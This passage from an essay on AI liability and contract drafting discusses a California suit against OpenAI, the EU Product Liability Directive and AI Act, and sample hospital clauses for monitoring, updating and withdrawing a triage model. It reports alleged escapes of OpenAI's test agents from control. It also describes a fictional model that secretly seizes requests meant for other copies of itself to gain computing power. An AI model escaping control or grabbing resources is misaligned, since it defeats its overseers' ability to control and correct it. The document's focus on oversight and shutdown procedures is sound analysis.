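The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares. The state therefore doesn't have to show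 that a model is a product or that OpenAI had supplied it to a customer.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There are two defendants, and OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one, and giving up profits could cost OpenAI much more.

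OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In early December the case was still at the complaint stage, and the state had not yet proved its allegations. Even a win for California would not directly establish what a developer owes to a customer's injured patient or employee.

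### How the European directive treats control

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles several questions that American courts are still debating. It requires every member state to make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The numbered recitals before its articles explain how lawmakers meant the articles to work.

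**Software is a product.** Article 4(1) of the directive expressly includes it. Under recital 13, this applies whether people store the software on a device or use it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A developer therefore cannot avoid the directive by hosting a model and calling it a service.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. It also has control over components and modifications that it supplies, authorises or consents to. The article doesn't state whether a manufacturer must meet both tests, but recital 19 indicates that being able to supply updates is enough.

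Control under this definition doesn't depend on ownership. A robot maker keeps control of machines it has sold if it can still send them updates, while a finance company that owns a fleet but can't update it has no control. The definition also omits monitoring and the power to switch a system off. A developer whose only remaining power over a customer's copy of a model was to stop it by withholding a new key might therefore lack control in the directive's sense.

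**A manufacturer that keeps control of a product can be held to later safety expectations.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts normally consider what people could expect when the product first went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control after that, under Article 7(2)(e) they use the date when its control ends. A robot that its maker updates until 2032 could therefore have to meet the expectations of 2032, although it would not be defective just because a better model exists (Article 7(3)).

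**A company that changes a product can become its manufacturer.** This happens under Article 8(2) if the company substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A hospital that retrained a general model to recommend doses might qualify. But if the developer had authorised the retraining, Article 4(5) suggests the change was within the developer's control, and the developer could be liable for it. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. An express licence to retrain goes further, so its drafter should define which changes the developer approves.

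A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defence if the manufacturer controlled the software, connected service or substantial modification that caused the defect, or if it failed to supply an update needed for safety.

Article 15 prevents a supplier from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, so the twelve-month caps in the Spot lease and in the two AI developers' terms would not affect her claim. The caps could still affect which company finally pays, because Article 15 protects only the injured person.

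The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A defendant may have to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible (Article 9), and if it fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)). Where technical complexity makes proof too difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely (Article 10(4)). According to recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works internally. These rules help less if the developer promised its customers that it would keep no records, because a court can only order it to disclose evidence that it has.

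### Who and what the directive leaves out

The directive covers products first placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, and it was unclear whether that directive applied to software. A model that went on sale in November 2026 would therefore stay under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially, in which case it would count as newly supplied under recital 40.

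Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability either. In the password example, customers could not claim for the leak itself, although a person might have a claim if an attacker then used a password to delete family photographs.

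The directive does not require anyone to issue updates (recital 51), so under it a developer may leave a dangerous model unrepaired and pay for the injuries. Liability makes that expensive, but a customer that wants the model repaired still needs a contract or another law, such as the EU's AI Act.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A drafter should read the statute in each country where people will use the system, because a directive doesn't by itself give a patient a claim against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to give the patient a claim. States generally can't offer stronger or weaker protection than the directive (3), but they decide how to calculate compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering.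 Article 18 also lets them make manufacturers liable, in some cases, for defects that nobody could have discovered.

### One medication model supplied in three ways

Suppose that in February 2027 a developer releases a model that advises patients on which medicines they can take together. A pharmacy chain offers it in an app under the chain's own name. At first the model's advice about two common drugs matches medical knowledge. In March 2028 the EU's medicines regulator warns that the combination can cause internal bleeding, but the developer does nothing. In June the app tells a patient that the drugs are safe together. She takes both, spends a month in hospital and loses €60,000 in wages and treatment costs. The chain closes the app and loses €200,000 in sales.

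The developer would probably first argue that the advice was information, which recital 13 excludes from the meaning of "product". The EU's highest court accepted a similar argument under the old directive in *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A model differs from a newspaper column because software produces its answer, and recital 13 recognises that running software can cause damage. The patient probably has the better argument, but a court would have to decide. The rest of this example assumes that she wins this point.

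With **hosted access**, the developer could have corrected the model at any time. Its control never ended, so a court would judge the model by what people could expect in June 2028. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that the advice was sound in 2027, because the defect came from a missing safety update (11(2)(c)). It also can't argue that nobody could have known, since the warning had been public for three months. It therefore owes the patient €60,000.

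The pharmacy chain is liable too, because Article 4(10) treats a company that puts its name on a product as the manufacturer. The patient can collect the whole €60,000 from either company (Article 12(1)), and the contract between them can't reduce that amount. But if the chain had accepted an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms, the developer might recover the money from the chain, which would then be paying for harm caused by an update that only the developer could have made. The chain can't recover its €200,000 in lost sales from anyone under the directive.

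With a **customer-held copy**, the developer could still have sent a corrected version, by courier if necessary, so it probably kept control and owes the €60,000. The result changes if it sent the correction in April and the chain never installed it. Under Recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update when it can't control the installation, for example when the owner fails to install it. The same reasoning should apply to a medical correction, and the patient would then claim from the chain. A developer should keep proof of when it sent each update and what warning came with it.

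A developer that releases a model's weights openly may fall outside the directive. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published the model for research would probably qualify, but a company that published it to attract customers for its paid services might not, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. It is also uncertain whether weights whose licence bans some uses would count as open-source software.

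If the directive does apply, the patient must show that the developer kept control after publishing the weights. The developer could have published a corrected version, which seems to count as the ability to supply an update, but it could not change copies that people had already downloaded, which suggests it lacked control. The pharmacy chain remains liable in either case, because it used the model in a commercial product (recital 15).

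The table shows how the developer's position changes with the cause of the harm. It leaves out the pharmacy chain, which would normally be liable to the patient in every case because the app carries its name.

| Cause of the harm | Hosted access | Customer-held copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was unsafe at release, and experts could have discovered this | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless the open-source exception applies |
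| Advice became unsafe, and the developer offered no correction | Liable | Probably liable | Uncertain, even if the exception does not apply |
| Developer offered a correction that the chain did not install | Does not arise, since the developer installs it | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Chain retrained the model and made it unsafe | Liable if it authorised the change | Liable if it authorised the change | Uncertain, since the licence may authorise any change |

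The last entry under open weights could alarm developers because Article 4(5), read literally, might put every modification that an open licence allows within the original developer's control. Courts will probably look for a narrower meaning, since lawmakers also wanted to protect open-source research, but commercial developers can't yet be sure that they will.

### Whether the rule rewards giving up control

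A developer might conclude from the directive that it should hand over its model and give up control of it. Its duty to keep the model safe would then be judged as of an earlier date, and it could blame any harm on later events.

The risk of liability is greatest for faults that nobody can discover at first. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if scientific knowledge could not reveal the defect when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it. That period of control lasts as long as a developer can update the model, so it ends earlier for a developer that gives up control.

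Suppose two developers release models with the same hidden fault. A year later, researchers publish a way to find it, and from then on each model injures one person a week, causing €60,000 in losses each time. One developer hosts its model, repairs it after four weeks and owes €240,000. The other published its model's weights and has no control over them, so the model goes on injuring people for a year and causes €3.12 million in losses. If the second developer can prove that nobody could have found the fault when it released the model, it owes nothing, and the developer that protected people better would pay more.

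If experts could have found the fault before release, the result is reversed. The second developer, if the directive applies to it, owes the full €3.12 million, and hosting has saved the first developer €2.88 million. Such cases are likely to be common with AI models, because most faults in the weights are there from the start. A developer remains liable for these faults for ten years after release, or up to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear (17).

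Giving up control is also difficult. Under Article 4(5), control depends on whether the manufacturer can supply an update, and a company that refuses to supply one still has that ability. A robot maker might build a machine that can't accept new software, but an AI developer still in business can nearly always produce new model weights. If people have come to expect safety updates for a certain kind of product, one that can't receive them might be defective for that reason.

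Developers also have commercial reasons to keep control, since they charge for hosted use and want to protect their weights from competitors. Smith even expected uncertainty about liability to push companies towards more control, because a company that can watch its products and repair them quickly can reduce claims. His argument seems convincing for a large developer that already hosts its models. It is weaker for a small company that would have to build a monitoring team, which might well publish its weights instead.

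In *The Risks of Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2023), Martin Kretschmer and colleagues argued that Europe should regulate AI mainly through liability. They proposed making developers jointly liable with the companies that deploy their models, and preventing developers from passing that liability down the supply chain by contract. The pharmacy chain's indemnity would then not protect the developer. A developer would also gain less by handing over its model, because the customer could no longer agree to cover the developer's share of the loss.

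This would fix the weakest part of the present directive, which protects the patient but lets a powerful developer pass the cost to its customer. But a developer might have to pay for a customer's reckless use that it had no way to see, and would probably charge careful customers more to cover the risk. Joint liability can also leave the richest company paying everything if the others go bankrupt. A workable version would still let a court divide the loss according to what each company could have prevented. The developer would pay more if the model needed an update, and the pharmacy chain would pay more if it had ignored one.

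### Europe's dispute over a second liability law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help claimants who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Because it applied to claims under national fault law, it could have covered some losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as harm from discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

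Members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes. Her comparison is a better argument for new legislation on testing than on finished products, since software makers are about to become liable in the same way as charger makers. The Product Liability Directive would probably do little for the victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the models were experimental and the target was a company.

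Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules and that Socialists and Greens were asking for more regulation while European developers fell behind. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for being reluctant to take the directive forward and said that no agreement was likely soon. He also said that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered parts of the problem.

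In an interview shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a fine under the Act punishes a company without compensating the person it harmed, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). He is right about fines, but his point about proof applies mainly to claims outside the Product Liability Directive, which has its own presumptions for complex technology.

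The two sides did not split strictly along party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection system. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman of OpenAI has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Reviving the 2022 proposal, which dealt with evidence and causation, would help some victims win in court, but the proposal would not have stopped a developer from making its customer repay the compensation.

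## Writing duties of upkeep, monitoring and withdrawal for AI developers

Liability law doesn't require anyone to repair a dangerous model, so that duty has to come from regulation or a contract. The European Union has written part of this duty into law, mostly for uses it considers high-risk and mostly from December 2027. A customer that wants more, or wants it sooner, has to negotiate for it.

### Duties in European law

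The EU's AI Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers. Neither robot lease requires this much. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

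The European Union amended the act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI omnibus, which postponed Article 20 and most other duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A triage system that is also a medical device could belong to both groups, so its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. The omnibus also lets the Commission limit the act's duties where device law already contains similar ones, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

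The omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring and incident reports, and the act's general start date stayed at August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. But these articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't start until December 2027, so the articles probably have little practical effect before then.

If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the act will cover it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a triage model in November 2027 might therefore never get the act's protection, and the developer would have a reason to avoid major improvements. That hospital needs a good contract more than a hospital that buys a year later does.

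A developer often supplies only the model, and another company builds the high-risk system around it. Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the developer will give. The omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. Separately, Article 25(2) requires a company to help others that turn its AI system into a high-risk one, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. A customer planning a medical use should check for such a ban before signing.

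The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the separate rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it has opened a complaints channel for companies that build on such models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the office's possible measures. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For the most advanced models, the code's safety chapter requires developers to track and report serious incidents and to assess risks before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter deals with large-scale dangers such as chemical attacks and loss of control over AI, so it probably wouldn't cover unsafe advice in a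 few hospitals.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, according to Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*. They must normally issue security updates free of charge and without delay, and keep each one available for at least ten years, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*. Sometimes a workaround or new instructions can replace a patch. These duties start in December 2027 and exclude medical devices. They concern only security, so they would cover a model that leaks passwords but probably not one that gives bad advice. Five years is still a useful benchmark for a contract, given that Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen months.

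### Eight duties for a contract

The sample clauses below are for a hospital that uses a model to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor first. The deadlines are short because a mistake could kill someone. A company that uses a model to draft marketing emails could accept much longer deadlines.

| Duty | Robot counterpart | Evidence of performance | Hosted access | Customer-held copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
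| 1. Define the system | The machine itself, which both sides can inspect | A list of versions with a digital fingerprint of each file | Developer records which version answered each request | Customer checks the fingerprint of the file it runs |
| 2. Fix safety defects | Repair or replacement | Times of the report, the stopgap and the repair | Developer installs the fix | Developer delivers the fix and customer installs it |
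| 3. Monitor | Owner may use log data but need not read it | A record of each alert and the decision on it | Developer can check requests, within agreed privacy limits | Customer sends counts and selected cases |
| 4. Report incidents | Spot's customer reports defects | Call logs and written reports | Developer may notice first | Customer usually notices first |
| 5. Test updates | Spot's customer chooses when to install a release | Dated test results | Developer offers both versions side by side | Customer tests on its own machines |
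| 6. Go back to an earlier version | A replacement robot | A timed practice run | Developer keeps the old version running | Customer stores the old version |
| 7. Withdraw a dangerous system | Repossession after default, with no duty to recall | Time from the order to the model's last answer | Developer stops the model | Customer must stop it when the developer orders |
| 8. Delete at the end | Return of the machine | A list of copies, a certificate and an inspection | Developer deletes the customer's data and retrained versions | Customer deletes every copy |

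### The system and its defects

An AI system usually consists of model weights, written instructions, filters, settings and sometimes a store of documents. A change to any of these can change its answers. If the contract defines the system as the weights alone, the developer could rewrite the instructions without creating a new version, so the testing clauses would not apply. But a definition that covers everything could make the developer responsible for documents that only the hospital can edit. A schedule that lists each part and who may change it avoids both problems.

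Customers of a hosted model may also have to choose between a fixed version and an address that always points to the newest one. The newest version brings fixes sooner, but it may not be the version a hospital tested last week. A hospital should choose a fixed version and handle urgent fixes separately.

"Defect" is the hardest term to define. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation, which OpenAI writes. A test on a fixed set of past cases gives a clearer answer, but a developer could tune its model to pass, and the test can't cover faults that nobody has imagined. A general standard such as "unreasonable risk" covers those faults but is open to dispute. The clause below uses both, and the customer needs to show a defect under only one.

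> Clause 1. The System consists of the items in Schedule 1 and any model derived from the listed weights. Whenever the Developer changes an item it controls, it shall assign a new version number and record a fingerprint of the changed item. A version has a Safety Defect if it fails the Acceptance Test in Schedule 2 or if, in its intended use, it creates an unreasonable risk of serious harm. A general warning that the System can make mistakes does not excuse a Safety Defect.

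### Safety fixes

A single repair deadline works badly for a model. Retraining may take weeks and may not succeed, so a developer would refuse a short deadline, but a long one would leave patients in danger. It is better to set one deadline for making the system safe, perhaps by adding a filter or switching it off, and a later one for a lasting repair.

The two sides also have to agree when the duty ends. A developer wants to stop supporting old versions because each one ties up staff and computers, while a hospital needs time to test a replacement. They could agree that the developer may retire any one version after a year but must keep some version supported for five years.

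> Clause 2. Within four hours of learning of a Safety Defect, the Developer shall give the Customer a safe way to contain it. Within 30 days, the Developer shall supply a version that does not have the defect and passes the Acceptance Test. If the Customer holds the copy, the Customer shall apply the containment measure within one hour of receiving that measure. The Developer shall support each version for at least twelve months and the System for at least five years.

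Without the one-hour duty on the customer, the developer could meet every deadline while the faulty model went on advising nurses.

### Monitoring and what it misses

O'Brien and colleagues list sources of warning, including repeated tests of the live model, automated checks on requests and answers, and reports from users, outside researchers and the press. They want developers to decide in advance which findings will trigger a response. Otherwise, developers have to debate whether each new alert matters.

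For a triage model, the main choice is whether the developer sees the requests or only statistics about them. The requests are medical records, so reading them intrudes on patients' privacy, and many hospitals would refuse. The hospital could instead count how often nurses overrule the model and send the developer that count, along with a few cases with the names removed. This is probably the better choice for a customer-held copy, since the hospital already has the records. But nurses who come to trust the model may stop overruling it, so the hospital should also count patients whom the model rated as low-risk and who came back as emergencies within three days.

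> Clause 3. The Developer shall run the Acceptance Test on every supported version each month and review every alert within four hours. The Customer shall alert the Developer if, in any six hours, staff raise three patients' urgency at least two levels above the System's recommendation. The Customer shall send monthly counts of such cases and of low-risk patients who return as emergencies within three days. Whoever runs the System shall keep its logs for at least six months.

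Six months is also the minimum for logs under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties.

Monitoring for misuse is difficult because of the volume of requests. Suppose a hosted model receives a million requests a day, of which ten are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would raise about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them genuine. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a day's work for eleven people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that reviewers who see mostly false alarms start to assume every alert is false. The researchers suggest a low threshold for mild automatic responses, such as filtering an answer, and a high threshold for shutting the model down.

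An attacker can also spread a plan over weeks of harmless-looking requests, none of which triggers an alert. A developer that hosts the model and keeps records might still connect the requests, but one that promised to keep no records can't. When customers hold their own copies, nobody can compare requests across customers. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A contract should therefore never require an alert before a model can be withdrawn. It should be enough for a credible outsider to show that the model is dangerous.

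### Incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died. For a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is 2 days. These deadlines are for informing a regulator and are far too long for warning a hospital that its model has become dangerous.

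The hospital and the developer each need to report faults to the other. The hospital will usually be the first to notice a fault in its own copy, but the developer may already have heard of the same fault from another hospital. Developers who object that their dealings with other customers are confidential can describe the fault without naming the customer.

The clause should also cover near misses, where a nurse corrected the model in time, because these often give the earliest warning. Reports of every small error would make the serious ones hard to find, so the sample clause covers only cases that could have caused serious harm. Lawyers on both sides may want to investigate before admitting anything, so the clause allows an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does, and states that reporting isn't an admission.

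> Clause 4. Each party shall telephone the other's duty officer within one hour of suspecting that the System has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm to anyone, including at another customer. It shall send a written report within 24 hours. A first report may be incomplete and is not an admission of liability.

The developer needs someone on call at night. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a provider that doesn't respond within 24 hours counts as unreachable under draft EU guidance, and its reporting duties pass to the deployer. A hospital could then have to investigate a model it didn't build.

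### Testing an update and going back

Suppose a hospital sees 20 urgent patients a day. Its current model wrongly rates 1 per cent of them as able to wait, and an update would raise that to 5 per cent. If the hospital installed the update without a test, the model would miss an average of one urgent patient a day, but none on more than a third of days, so staff could take a week or more to see a pattern. A test on 1,000 past urgent cases would show about 50 misses, compared with about ten for the current model, and the hospital could run it in an afternoon.

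Past cases may not resemble next winter's patients, so the hospital can also run the new version alongside the old one for a week, without letting it affect anyone's care, and compare their recommendations. The extra week is worthwhile for a routine improvement, but it could do more harm than good if the update repairs a dangerous flaw, so the clause allows a shorter test in that case. It requires the developer to name the flaw, since a developer could otherwise call every update urgent.

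> Clause 5. The Customer may refuse an update until it has passed the Acceptance Test and run alongside the current version for seven days without affecting patients. If the update repairs a Safety Defect or security flaw that the Developer has named in writing, the Customer may refuse it only until it has passed the Acceptance Test.

If an update goes wrong, going back to the previous version is usually the quickest remedy. A developer that hosts the system has to keep computers ready to run the old version, so it will want to limit how long it does this. A customer that holds its own copy can store both versions, but it can't use the old one if its key expired when the new one arrived.

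Returning to an earlier version can also destroy evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. This probably doesn't prevent anyone from switching off a dangerous model, but the hospital should save the faulty version first if it can do so quickly. Many licences forbid customers to make copies, so the contract has to permit this copy.

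> Clause 6. For 90 days after each update, the Developer shall keep the previous version available and any key to it valid. The Customer may return to that version without the Developer's consent, unless the Developer has withdrawn it for a Safety Defect. The Customer may save a copy of a faulty version and its logs as evidence, and shall do so before changing versions unless this would delay patient care. The parties shall practise changing versions twice a year and record how long it takes.

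### Withdrawing a dangerous model

O'Brien and colleagues list measures ranging from blocking users to full shutdown. Each comes in several forms, and a developer can combine them. The developer can block users one at a time or shut out everyone except an approved list of customers. It can limit a model by reducing how much text the model handles at once, or by stopping it from using other software or setting its own next steps. For a shutdown, the developer can take the model off the market, cut the power to its computers, destroy it, or keep it out of use until independent reviewers approve its return.

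A developer is more likely to act at all if it can take measures milder than a shutdown, which breaks every product built on the model and sends customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw widely used models. A triage model that a hospital has relied on for two years would be hard to withdraw. If the fault affects only children, the developer could order the hospital to stop using the model for children and leave the rest of the service running.

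The developer has to do most of the work before an emergency. It should identify the failures it fears most, set a trigger for each, write a plan that assigns every task to a named team, and agree on fallbacks with customers whose work affects people's safety. A fallback could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

The plan must also specify who can order a shutdown. In one fictional case, a model secretly takes over requests meant for other copies of itself to get more computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down at about five in the morning without waking the chief executive, because the plan allows it. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. In a hospital, the senior nurse on duty should have the same power. She will sometimes stop a model that was working properly, and a crowded emergency department will slow down for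 an hour or two. These interruptions seem acceptable if the staff have practised working without the model.

A contract that makes a developer pay compensation for every hour of downtime gives it a reason to keep a dangerous model running or restart it too soon. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exempting exceptional cases from uptime guarantees. But a broad exemption would let a developer describe any ordinary failure as a safety measure, so the clause below requires a written explanation.

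For a customer-held copy, their most important demand is that the developer require partner companies with access to the weights to carry out its corrections, since it may be unable to do so itself. The same requirement should apply to a hospital that holds a copy and to any contractor that runs the hospital's computers. If they refuse, the developer can fall back on an expiring key, but this may take weeks to work.

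A hospital could reasonably object that it knows better than a distant developer whether a sudden stop would endanger patients. But if the hospital could overrule the order, the developer couldn't be sure of withdrawing anything. The clause instead gives the hospital an hour to switch to its fallback, which should be enough if it has practised.

> Clause 7. If the Developer reasonably suspects a Safety Defect, it shall order the mildest measure in Schedule 3 that will protect patients. The Customer and its contractors shall carry out the order within one hour. The Customer's senior nurse on duty may also stop the System at any time. The Customer shall maintain and practise a way of working without the System. After a stop, the System may return to use only when the version concerned has passed the Acceptance Test, the Developer has confirmed that it is safe, and the Customer's medical director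 has approved. Time out of use does not breach any uptime promise if the Developer explains its order in writing within 24 hours.

European lawmakers have adopted part of this approach since 2023, notably in Article 20. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires developers of the most advanced models to define who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risk, and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' recommendation that developers set up dedicated teams.

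There are also signs of the approach in practice. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business cut off access to two Claude models at Anthropic's request, which is roughly what a partner would do under this approach, although the cause was a government directive. Contracts have changed less, and the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic still don't name a dangerous model as a ground for suspension.

### Proof of deletion

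No check can rule out a hidden copy of a model, so the drafter can only choose how much evidence of deletion to ask for.

A signed certificate is cheap and makes a named person answerable for a false statement. An inspection is more convincing but costs more, and a hospital won't want strangers searching servers that hold patient records. An independent inspector bound by medical confidentiality would be a sensible compromise. Either method works much better if the customer has kept a list of copies from the first day, because few people can remember three years later where the backups were stored.

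The clause also needs exceptions, because a customer that deleted everything on the last day might destroy logs it must legally keep, or the only evidence of what went wrong.

> Clause 8. The Customer shall keep a list of every copy of the System, including backups and derived models. Within 30 days after the contract ends, the Customer shall delete them all, and a named officer shall certify the deletion. An independent inspector paid by the Developer may check once during the following year. The Customer may keep logs for as long as the law requires, and a faulty version while an authority is investigating it. The Developer shall delete the Customer's data and any version trained on it within the same 30 days, with the same exceptions.

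Under hosted access, the last sentence matters most because the customer has no copy to delete. A hospital that has paid to retrain a hosted model on its own cases may want to negotiate for a copy or a longer deadline, because it couldn't easily replace the model once it was deleted.

### An unsafe update in a hospital

It is October 2028, and both sets of high-risk rules are in force. A hospital runs its own copy of a triage model that it bought in September. The developer sends version 4.2, which repairs a security flaw, so clause 5 allows the hospital to require only the Acceptance Test. The new version passes, but it treats a missing blood-pressure reading as normal. The test doesn't reveal this because every test case includes a reading, which busy nurses often leave out at night.

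The last column shows what might happen under a weaker contract that lets the developer provide updates as it sees fit, makes the hospital responsible for checking the model's answers, and forbids the hospital from copying the software.

| Time | What happens | Clause | Under the weak contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:00 | The hospital installs version 4.2 after the test | 5 | The hospital installs it without a test |
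| 08:00 | For the third time since 02:00, a nurse raises a patient's urgency by two levels | 3 | Each nurse corrects her own patient and nobody counts |
| 08:10 | The senior nurse stops the model, and staff switch to a paper protocol | 7 | Nobody knows who may stop it, and there is no protocol |
| 08:20 | Staff use the logs to find and call patients whom the model rated as low-risk overnight | 3 | The logs may be incomplete |
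| 08:30 | The hospital telephones the developer's duty officer | 4 | The hospital emails the support address |
| 08:45 | Technicians save version 4.2 and its logs | 6 | The licence forbids the copy |
| 09:30 | The developer finds the fault and orders 14 other hospitals to stop using version 4.2 within an hour | 4 and 7 | The developer has no contractual duty to warn them |
| 11:30 | The developer advises going back to version 4.1 with its outside connections closed, because it still has the security flaw | 2 and 6 | The key to version 4.1 has expired |
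| 12:15 | Version 4.1 passes the test, and the medical director approves its use | 7 | Version 4.2 is still running |
| 12:50 | A man whom the model rated as low-risk at 04:30 dies after returning by ambulance | 4 | The death may be the first sign of a problem |

The hospital must then telephone the developer again within an hour and report the death in writing by 12:50 on Wednesday. European law also required the hospital, under Article 26, to suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay once it had reason to think the system was dangerous. The developer must correct or withdraw version 4.2 and tell the other hospitals under Article 20, whatever its contracts contain. But these articles don't provide a telephone number or set a one-hour deadline.

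The death probably has to be reported under medical device law instead of the AI Act. If the triage model is a medical device, the AI Act requires incident reports only for violations of fundamental rights, and device law governs the rest, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains. The contract should name the right authority for each kind of incident, so that nobody has to work this out when a death occurs.

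If each hospital sees ten patients an hour, the first hospital's model assessed about 60 people before the nurse stopped it. If the 14 other hospitals installed the update at the same time and all stopped using it by 10:30, the faulty version would have assessed about 1,250 people altogether. If, under the weak contract, it ran everywhere until the support team answered the email at 15:00 on Wednesday, the total would be 5,550.

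Nearly all of that difference comes from the developer's warning to the other hospitals. If the first hospital had acted just as quickly but the developer had warned nobody else, the total would still have been about 5,240. A hospital negotiating alone might not think to ask for a duty to warn, because it mainly protects other hospitals' patients. But the duty would be just as useful to that hospital if the fault had appeared somewhere else first.

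Even the stronger contract didn't prevent the man's death. When the model misjudged him at 04:30, too few nurses had overruled it to trigger an alert. The hospital could lower the trigger from three corrections to one, but it would then get many more false alarms. The Acceptance Test was the better chance to catch the fault, but it had been shortened. Before anyone installs version 4.3, the developer and the hospital should add cases with missing readings to the test and run the new version alongside 4.1 for the full week, since the hospital can manage with 4.1 in the meantime.

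## Paying for upkeep and securing it if the provider fails

The hospital in the triage example needs a developer that answers the phone at 08:30 on a Tuesday. A contract can require this, but a developer that is paid the same whether or not it does the work has a reason to do as little as possible, and one that goes bankrupt may stop doing the work altogether.

### Rolls-Royce and payment by the flying hour

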